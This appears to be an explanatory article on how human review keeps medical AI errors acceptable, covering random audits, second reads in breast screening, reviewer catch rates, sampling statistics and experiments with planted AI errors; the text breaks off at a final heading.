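# Human review of medical AI: whether sampling, second reads and reviewer metrics keep errors acceptable

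## Where people stay involved when AI handles most cases

Medical services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to assess mammograms, skin photographs and scans, and a few let the software decide some cases alone. Rules for these systems commonly call for oversight by a clinician, usually known as "human in the loop". *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes this as professionals reviewing outputs, and correcting them where necessary, before the outputs influence a patient's care. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what the AI produces, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). Toro-Tobon and his colleagues think this approach rests on a fragile assumption, that clinicians already short of time can also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex software.

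That assumption is hardest to meet when there are far more cases than staff have time to review. Suppose a breast screening service takes 100,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. An AI system judges every image, and staff can fully review only some. Fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have cancer, as the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert notes in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, so suppose that 800 of the 100,000 do. Suppose also that the AI has a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it correctly flags) of 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) of 95%. These two rates are invented but plausible. The AI would then flag 720 of the cancers and miss 80. It would also wrongly flag 4,960 of the 99,200 healthy women and clear the other 94,240.

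Staff can spend their limited hours checking a random sample of the AI's decisions, reading some or all of the images a second time, or measuring how good their own checking is. Many services will combine these.

### Random audit

In a random audit, the AI's decision usually takes effect before a clinician checks it. For example, the software clears an image and the patient receives a letter saying that all is well. Weeks later, the service picks a random sample of the year's decisions for a clinician to check. This clinician is called a reviewer, or a reader when the case is an image. The reader examines the image, preferably without seeing the AI's decision, and records an opinion, which the service compares with the AI's decision.

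If the reader finds a cancer that the AI cleared, the service can call that woman back, though late. The audit doesn't help women whose images fell outside the sample, and a small sample will contain few of the 80 misses. An audit therefore mainly produces an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which managers can use to change a threshold or switch the system off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and step in on exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Random audit belongs to the last group, and it can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late.

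Some patients in England already receive a decision that no clinician has checked. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a patient whose lesion DERM labels benign can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching it, while a dermatologist reviews any lesion labelled cancer or pre-cancer. NHS England expects the software to discharge around 30% of cases. It suggests that a clinician at each site also read every case at first, and that DERM work alone once the site is confident in the arrangement. For patients with black or brown skin, the clinician's read should continue throughout the three-year evaluation because these patients make up fewer of the cases so far. Where the second read has stopped, a wrongly discharged cancer will be found only through later monitoring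 or because the patient comes back.

### Second reading

A second read takes place before the result goes out, so staff can still correct an error. Its established form is double reading, in which two readers assess the same image, traditionally without seeing each other's opinion. The NHS guidance *Breast screening* makes double reading mandatory in England but leaves blinding optional, and it notes that paperwork can reveal the first reader's opinion. When the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to limit unnecessary recalls. Arbitration cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed, because cases they both cleared are not sent on.

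AI can replace one of the two human readers in breast screening. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using archived mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's historical decision, replaced the second reader's with the AI's, and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate under each centre's normal rules. Human screen readings halved. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall, so part of the work moved to arbitration, which is slower and more demanding.

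When staff cannot read every image even once, they can use triage, in which the AI's score determines how much human reading each image gets. The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* reports that in the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. Every image in that trial still had a human reader. In the running example's more extreme version, staff read only the 5,680 images that the AI flagged. They could dismiss many of the 4,960 false alarms, but would never see the 80 cancers the AI missed. A service can reduce this risk by letting the AI clear an image only when it is very unlikely to show disease. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate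 MRI system that rules out disease conservatively in this way and sends uncertain scans to manual review.

The choice between these layouts changes the workload and the number of recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled more than a million screening examinations and found that triage cut initial readings by 44–70% and recalls by 11% on average. With AI as an independent reader, routine readings halved, but the change in recalls ranged from a fall of 20% to a rise of 90%, depending on the arbitration rules and how often the AI and the reader disagreed. Overall cancer detection was almost the same as with ordinary double reading. This is only partly reassuring, because a detection rate doesn't include the cancers a programme misses.

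The order of reading also matters. EDITH, the British trial that began recruiting in November 2026 and expects nearly 700,000 women, is testing whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. In one arm the AI grades the images before the specialists look, and in another it rechecks them afterwards, according to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). A reader who already knows the AI's verdict is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) considers the danger greatest when the reader is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The US health-quality agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may also grow less vigilant when an AI model seldom errs, and so miss the few errors that occur. In the running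 example, a reader rechecking the cleared images would look at nearly 1,200 of them, on average, for each missed cancer.

Readers may influence one another even without AI. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study of 83,265 Scottish screening examinations, the second reader was initially blinded to the first opinion but could choose to view it, and readers' opinions varied with whether they read first or second. Asking the AI last prevents it from influencing the clinician, but the clinician's text, which a language model takes as input, can then influence the model's answer. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record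 their own judgment before seeing the model's answer, and that disagreements go to an independent second clinician.

### Measuring the reviewers

Random audit and second reading both depend on people noticing errors, and a service can measure whether they do. The simplest measures need only a log of what the AI concluded and how the reviewer responded. They are the agreement rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the override rate, which is the share the reviewer changes or rejects. The catch rate, which is the share of AI errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer notices and corrects, is more informative, but computing it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way is to mix known wrong outputs into real or simulated cases, without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many the reviewer catches.

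How often a reader agrees with the AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well the reader catches the AI's errors. A reader who accepted all 94,320 of the AI's clearances without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would catch none of the 80 cancers the AI missed.

Measurement of this kind can't help the patient whose case is being reviewed, but it helps later patients if the service retrains a weak reviewer, gives reviewers more time or changes the design. Breast screening has measured its human readers in a similar way for years. Under the NHS guidance, each reader reports at least 5,000 cases a year and compares their own recall and cancer detection rates with national averages. A reader with high recall and low detection has to look for the cause. NICE assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*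 (2025) suggests that the company behind DERM track the rate of diagnostic disagreement over time as a sign of automation bias. A falling rate could mean that clinicians have stopped thinking for themselves, but it could equally mean that they have learned from the software or that the mix of patients has changed, so other evidence is needed to interpret the trend.

### Three error rates

People discussing the safety of these designs often confuse the error rate of the AI with that of the reviewer or of the two working together. The AI's rate is measured by running the software with nobody intervening; in the example, it misses 80 cancers and raises 4,960 false alarms. A reviewer working unaided also has an error rate. Double reading raises cancer detection by roughly 10%, so in *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, the Royal College of Radiologists expects about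 a tenth of the cancers a centre finds to be ones that one reader picked up and the other missed. That figure excludes cancers that both readers missed.

Patients are affected by the combined error rate of the clinician and the model, which can't be calculated from their separate rates. Amoei and colleagues give an invented audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. The 1.5% is roughly double that, as one would expect if some cases are hard for everyone. If the two work together and keep every answer they agree on, their combined error rate could range from 1.5%, with every disagreement resolved correctly, to 15.5%, with every disagreement resolved wrongly. A clinician who always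 deferred to the model would have the model's 7.5% error rate, so the review would not reduce errors.

Evidence is mixed on whether people working with AI do better than either alone. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they outperform both AI alone and clinicians alone, but it is a narrative review that pools no results. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The meta-analysis deserves more weight, although it does not settle the question for any one clinical task. Even within a single task, the answer can depend on the measure. In a sleep-scoring study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), teams typically did no better than the AI at marking individual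 events, but teams that used a transparent AI as a quality check frequently beat the AI on the overall counts that matter clinically.

Warren and colleagues show that human arbitration can dismiss cancers that the first reader or the AI flagged. They studied interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of these at the original screen, but only 8.8% remained as recalls after arbitration because the human pairs overruled many of the correct flags. The same arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, sparing many healthy women a recall.

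In a random audit, the combined error rate stays close to the AI's own, however skilled the auditors are, because most decisions go out without human review.

### What "acceptable" can mean

Most trials test whether the new arrangement is no worse than present practice. Researchers choose a margin in advance and check whether any loss is smaller. Warren and colleagues allowed a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity and in specificity. The AI arm passed, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% for two human readers. MASAI found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports as non-inferior. The size of the margin is a value judgment. In the running example, a true loss of just under five points of sensitivity would mean almost 40 more missed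 cancers a year and still count as no worse. Because present practice is the benchmark, any faults it has are also built into the standard.

A fixed ceiling on errors does not depend on present practice, but someone has to choose the number. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital after a new AI tool for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient there. The staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also far readier to forgive a radiologist than a machine for missing a cancer. Two of them reasoned that software repeats its mistakes systematically, while one radiologist's bad day affects few patients. For screening,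 a single ceiling on all errors is close to useless. A service that cleared all 100,000 women without reading any mammograms would miss every cancer, yet its error rate would be 0.8%, far below both Copenhagen figures.

There is a case for weighting errors by harm. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the AI's misses from 80 to 40 but double its false alarms from 4,960 to 9,920. The change is worth making only if one missed cancer matters more than 124 false alarms, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Cancers also vary in the harm they do. The EDITH researchers want to detect cancer earlier but avoid diagnosing mild lesions that would never have caused symptoms. Amoei and colleagues take a simpler approach, asking each hospital to set a separate, tighter limit on errors for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

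All of these standards need a source of truth independent of both the AI and the reviewers. If the readers' verdict serves as the truth, the readers are perfect by definition and the AI can at best match them. Using agreement between the readers and the AI instead means that any errors they share count as correct. In the London data, the two human readers had flagged 100% of the screen-detected cancers before arbitration, because those cancers were found through their recalls. When Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and added interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, the figure fell to 55.7%.

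Biopsies provide an independent check on the women the service recalls. For the women it clears, the check has to come from follow-up, for instance through the national cancer registry that NICE names as a possible data source for DERM. A later diagnosis does not prove that anyone overlooked something visible, because some interval cancers were hidden in dense tissue or grew quickly between screens, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains. Follow-up is also slow. England invites women for screening every three years, so a service that introduced AI today would wait three years for the full count of interval cancers among the first women it screened.

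## What sampling and second reads can achieve on paper

Follow-up takes years, but a service can calculate in advance roughly what an audit or a second read will achieve. If a service handles 100,000 cases a year and its AI makes a serious error in 0.2% of them, that is 200 serious errors a year. The error rate and most of the figures in the calculations below are invented to show how the quantities combine.

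### What a random audit finds

Suppose clinicians review a random 5% of the cases, or 5,000. On average, that sample contains 10 of the 200 errors. If the clinicians catch 60% of those, they find 6 and 194 remain. Even catching all 10 would leave 190.

Random review removes errors only in proportion to the number of cases reviewed. At a 60% catch rate, staff would have to review 83% of all cases to find half of the 200 errors. Reviewing every case would still leave 80 errors.

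The six errors are more useful for estimating the year's total. Dividing 6 by the catch rate, and then by the share of cases sampled, gives 200 again. But chance has a large effect on such a small count. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, so the service would know only that the year's total was between about 70 and 440. The service would also need to know the catch rate. Managers who assumed that their reviewers noticed every error would estimate 120 errors instead of 200.

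Small samples are imprecise even when errors are common. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation for the clinician. A subset of 115 notes gave an interval of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share of notes with a confirmed fault, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. The strictness of the review had an even larger effect, as changing only the review standard moved the share of notes flagged from 28% to 97%. An audit's error rate therefore means little without the reviewers' definition of an error.

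### How quickly an audit detects a change

Suppose the AI's error rate doubles, perhaps after a software update. A year's sample would then contain about 20 errors on average instead of 10. Actual counts vary around these averages, roughly following a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k errors is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

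With an average of 10, a count of 16 or more occurs by chance about 5% of the time. A service that accepts this false alarm rate could set its alarm at 16, which would detect a doubling of the average to 20 about 84% of the time. With a 60% catch rate, the averages fall to 6 and 12. An alarm at 11 then keeps false alarms just under 5% but detects the doubling only about 65% of the time.

| Audit | Average errors found, before and after doubling | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
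|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases in a year, perfect reviewers | 10 and 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 5,000 cases in a year, 60% catch rate | 6 and 12 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 1,250 cases in a quarter, perfect reviewers | 2.5 and 5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 10,000 cases in a year, perfect reviewers | 20 and 40 | 28 | 5% | 98% |
| 500 cases in a year, perfect reviewers | 1 and 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |

By the time the year's count is in, the doubling has caused 200 additional errors. Counting every quarter gives an earlier warning, but each quarter's sample is so small that it detects the doubling only 38% of the time. Quarterly counts also cause more false alarms, and about 16% of ordinary years would have at least one. If the error rate rose fivefold instead, a single quarter's sample would set off the alarm more than 98% of the time, provided the reviewers noticed the errors.

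The power of an audit depends on how many errors the sample contains, and the percentage of cases reviewed is a poor guide to that number. In the last row of the table, a service with 10,000 cases a year audits 5% of them, and the sample contains one error on average. A large laboratory therefore learns far more than a small one from rechecking a fixed percentage of cases, such as the 10% long used for cervical smears.

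All of this assumes a steady catch rate. If the AI's errors doubled while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, the reviewers would still find about six errors a year and the alarm would not go off.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring of clinical AI should use methods with explicit guarantees on both false alarms and missed changes. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says evaluators should report the size and frequency of their audits, the threshold for action, and which changes the audit could detect and how quickly.

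Real audits can be much smaller than the invented ones here. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes a system that processed about 593,000 studies over 2021 and 2022. Testers checked a random sample of 20 studies a month at first and later 80 a month, for a total of 1,160. At an error rate of 0.2%, the whole sample would contain two or three errors. It could reveal a system failing badly, but not a doubling of a rare error. Evidence on how well monitoring works in live services is also thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a scoping review, found that the strongest evidence came from a small number of studies, mostly in high-income settings.

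### When the sample contains no errors

A sample can contain no errors even when the true error rate is above zero. If each case has probability p of an error, the probability that n cases contain none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of an error-free sample is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this result, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

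If an audit of 5,000 cases finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which would mean up to 60 errors in 100,000 cases. If the audit covers only 300 cases and also finds none, the limit is 1%, or up to 1,000 errors.

The calculation assumes that reviewers would have noticed any error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thorough the detection methods were when no harms are reported. In an AI audit, the service can adjust for imperfect reviewers by changing the limit to 3/(n × catch rate). At a 60% catch rate, 5,000 apparently clean cases give a limit of 0.1%, or 100 errors in 100,000 cases. If reviewers noticed no errors at all, every sample would look clean, regardless of its size.

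The rule also gives the smallest sample that could support a particular claim. To show that the error rate is below 0.2%, a service needs 1,500 cases with no errors found if its reviewers catch every error, or 2,500 if they catch 60% of them. An AI with an error rate just under 0.2% will rarely produce such a sample, and even one with a true error rate of 0.1% would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 cases without an error.

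A service can design its audit to tolerate an occasional error. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan at the Mayo Clinic, where a neural network helps technologists look for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. The laboratory issues about 444 negative results every six months. Experts recheck 14 of them at random each month, and more than one error among the 84 rechecked in six months leads to an investigation. They found one error in the first six-month period.

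That result let the laboratory say, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of its negatives were right, so up to about 22 of the 444 could still have been wrong. The plan is better at ruling out gross failure than at detecting a modest decline. The laboratory would investigate about 24% of the time if 5 of the 444 negatives were wrong, and about 59% of the time if 10 were.

### Random and targeted samples

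Reviewing cases at random is an inefficient way to find errors if the AI gives some sign of which answers are doubtful. Suppose the AI reports low confidence in 10,000 of the 100,000 cases, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. If reviewers use all 5,000 reviews on low-confidence cases, they will see about 60 errors and catch about 36. They would catch about 6 in a random sample of the same size.

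But these reviewers never see the 80 errors that the AI made with confidence, so the audit results would be the same if there were 160. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, sending uncertain cases to a specialist or a second AI judge likewise works only if the first judge identifies the hard cases. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) studied a way of deciding which AI outputs need human review, and concluded that tests before launch cannot replace continued monitoring of errors among the cases that skip review.

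Outside medicine, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment errors in the US food-assistance programme and compared two designs. In one, staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged. In the other, they also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate with AI-guided review alone and 25 with the combination. A weakness of the combination was that flagged cases received no further ordinary review, so if staff failed to correct a flagged error, nobody looked at it again.

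A service can divide its reviews between the two groups and still estimate the overall error rate, provided it records each case's chance of selection. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses this method, called stratified sampling, to audit clinical AI decisions. Suppose reviewers check 2,500 low-confidence cases and 2,500 confident ones. Each low-confidence case then represents 4 cases in the full caseload, and each confident case represents 36. Perfect reviewers would find about 30 errors in the first group and about 2.2 in the second. Multiplying these counts by 4 and 36 gives about 120 and 80 errors, which add up to the full 200.

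This is a good compromise, although an estimate based on about two errors is very uncertain. A service that mainly wants to correct errors should put more of its reviews into doubtful cases, and one that needs to know whether the AI is getting worse should put more into random cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend both. Reviewers would target rare, atypical or urgent presentations and signs of trouble such as unsupported citations, while the hospital would keep recalculating error counts from samples of its practice.

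Random checks of cases the AI classified with high confidence matter most when no clinician sees those cases. Hospitals usually learn about reporting errors from discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that this source of information is lost when software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal.

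### When the AI and the reader both miss

A second read helps when the reader notices what the AI missed. The chance that a cancer gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given that the AI missed).

If the AI misses 10% of cancers and the reader misses 20% of those, together they miss 2% of all cancers. If the reader misses 60% of the cancers the AI missed, the combined figure is 6%. In the earlier breast screening example, where the AI missed 80 of 800 cancers, the two together would miss 16 or 48.

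The reader's ordinary miss rate is the right second factor only if the cancers the AI missed were no harder than the rest. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied an earlier generation of mammography software, but their mathematics still applies. They wrote the joint miss rate as the product of the two ordinary miss rates, plus a covariance that is positive when the reader and the machine tend to miss the same cases.

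Suppose 640 of the 800 cancers are easy to see and 160 are hard. The AI misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 16 + 64 = 80, or 10%. The reader, who never sees the AI's answer, misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for a total of 64 + 96 = 160, or 20%. Multiplying the overall rates would predict 16 joint misses. The actual number is about 40, half of what the AI missed, and almost all of them are hard cancers. The joint miss rate is therefore about 5%, which is the 2% predicted by multiplying the overall rates plus a covariance of 3 percentage points.

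A less accurate AI can therefore lead to fewer joint misses. An AI that misses 17.5% of the easy cancers but only 5% of the hard ones would miss 120 cancers in total, 50% more than the first AI, yet it and the same reader would jointly miss only 16. Strigini and colleagues wanted designers to consider this kind of trade-off. Conversely, an update can make the AI more accurate on average but increase joint misses if its remaining errors shift to the cases that clinicians find difficult.

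There is good reason to expect a positive covariance between human and AI errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each ran one million tests, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For mammography, they cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (2024) as evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The Mayo laboratory's single error in 84 fits the pattern, though one case proves little. That case lacked a cell marker called CD5, as did 5 of the 13 positive cases that the network missed and technologists corrected, but this time the technologist missed it too. Human and AI errors may still overlap less than the errors of two AI systems would. Amoei and colleagues also report a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which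 physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

Seeing the AI's answer can raise the second factor further. Readers who see no mark on an image may search it less carefully, so their chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the AI found it. Strigini and colleagues therefore used a separate model for this arrangement, with one reader miss rate for cancers the AI flags and another for cancers it misses. Data from readers working alone cannot supply either rate.

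In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers saw the marks that a first reader, either AI or human, had made on the images. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of the 52 readings (62%) where the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of the 316 (4%) where the first reader had found it. Both readers missed the cancer about five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and the study had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening would. Because every second reader saw the first reader's marks, the figures also can't separate the effect of hard images from the first reader's influence.

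A service needs a very large sample to measure how often the clinician and the model err on the same case. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases by Amoei and colleagues, the 95% interval for the rate of these joint errors ran from 0.9% to 2.5%. They suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with truly independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

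Second reads can still be useful. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first radiologist's recalls among 99,013 screening examinations led to 616 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist, who did not know the first's opinion, added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms. Reading every image twice corrects many more errors than a 5% audit can, but it doubles the number of readings.

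### Estimating what both readers missed

With two independent readers, researchers can estimate how many cases both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. In its classic form, researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch carry tags (Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues, 2016, *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*).

Suppose one reader finds 80 cancers, another finds 70, and 60 of these are the same. Together they have found 90. The second reader found 60 of the first reader's 80, or 75%. If the second reader finds 75% of all cancers, the total must be 70/0.75, or about 93, which leaves about three that neither reader found. Multiplying the 20 cancers only the first reader found by the 10 only the second found, then dividing by the 60 both found, gives the same answer of 3.3. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause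 mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the two readers missing cancers independently. When some cancers are hard for everyone, those the first reader found are easier than average, so the second reader finds a larger share of them than of all cancers. In the example with 640 easy and 160 hard cancers, the AI finds 720, the reader finds 640, and both find 600 of the same cancers. The formula estimates a total of 768 cancers, with 8 missed by both, but there are actually 800, with 40 missed by both.

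*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes the same bias in disease records and strongly recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can assess how much the sources depend on one another. Using three sources does not fully remove the bias. Braeye and colleagues simulated disease surveillance with three sources and tried five estimation methods in eight scenarios. No method was unbiased in every scenario, and in the most complex one, even the methods that allowed for dependence could be wrong by 20–30%.

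A random audit is a better solution because the AI's flags don't affect which patients are sampled. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the two-source estimate is valid when one source is a simple random sample drawn without regard to the other. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports that even a small random sample, combined with an existing surveillance system, can give much more precise results than the classic method.

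In the breast screening example, staff could pick 5,000 women at random and use a thorough independent examination to find out which of them have cancer, which would be about 40. If the AI had flagged 36 of the 40, its sensitivity would be about 90%, and the 720 cancers it found in the whole population would imply 800 in total. With only 40 cancers in the sample, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%. The examination must also be able to find cancers that are hard to detect, many of which another reader looking at the same mammograms would miss again.

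Services can also review earlier images after a cancer is found. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two experienced radiologists compared 729 confirmed cancers with earlier mammograms that two screening readers had reported as normal. They separated the cancers that had been visible but missed by both readers from those that had shown only minor signs or none.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

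When time is short, reviewers look first at cases where the AI and the clinician disagree. An interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), found that comparing AI results with radiologists' reports afterwards was fairly common because it is relatively simple. Checking disagreements makes sense for improving care, since one side must be wrong whenever the two differ on a yes-or-no question. But it gives a biased measure of accuracy because it treats every agreement as correct.

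Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on evaluating diagnostic tests includes an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of them (95.9%) and disagree on 9. An evaluator sends only the 9 disagreements to a definitive test, which confirms the new test's result in 8. Counting those 8 as agreements raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220 (99.5%).

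The definitive test, applied to all 220 patients, shows that the new test was wrong in 8 cases and right in 96.4% of patients. In 7 of the 8 cases the old test had given the same wrong result, so the recheck could not have found these errors, and the evaluator reported 99.5%.

This procedure can only raise apparent agreement or leave it unchanged, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even replacing the definitive test with a coin flip would raise apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for use without a perfect reference, says that experts typically advise against the practice.

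Some studies still retest discrepant results and then report the improved agreement. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) retested 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) was more careful. Its third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers reclassified nothing, partly because they had retested only the discordant specimens.

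The FDA says evaluators must also apply a reference standard to at least some of the agreements to estimate accuracy without this bias. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* calls for random review of agreements by auditors who do not know the AI's verdict. Because mistakes are rare, auditors must review many agreements to find a few errors. In the example with easy and hard cancers, the AI and the reader both clear 40 women who have cancer. A random 5% sample of the agreed clearances would include about two of them.

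## Experiments that plant AI errors and count how many are caught

Most of the calculations above assume that reviewers catch 60% of the AI errors they see. A service can't measure the real rate in everyday practice, because if it knew which outputs were wrong, it would already have corrected them.

Researchers plant AI errors in cases with known answers and count how many the clinicians correct. They use invented or archived cases so that no real patient is knowingly given a wrong answer.

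A high catch rate is not enough by itself, because a clinician who rejected every output would catch every error but also discard all the good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes this opposite of automation bias as algorithmic aversion.

Researchers also need to know what clinicians would have done without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging trainees, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. Only a comparison with the same cases read without AI can show how many mistakes the AI caused, and several of the experiments below lack this comparison.

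### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, and the physician edits and sends it. Biro and colleagues simulated this work in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts were wrong.

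One wrong draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed this last error.

Physicians did little better on the other three errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). On average, a physician caught about one third of the wrong drafts, and one physician corrected all four.

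With only 20 participants, these figures are imprecise. Five of the 20 caught the error, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 9% to 49%. Even the top of that range is below the 60% assumed earlier, though a different error might be easier to spot.

A catch rate of one third would greatly weaken the designs in the previous section. In the service with 200 serious errors among 100,000 cases, reviewing every case would leave about 133 errors instead of 80. The 5% audit would find three or four errors in an ordinary year. To keep false alarms below 5%, managers would have to set the alarm at eight errors, which would detect a doubling of the AI's error rate only 35% of the time.

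Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in. A service that treated every edit as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 95% called the drafts helpful and 75% believed they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many correct drafts made the physicians less attentive. This is plausible, but testing it would require varying the share of wrong drafts. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing a reply from scratch.

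### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

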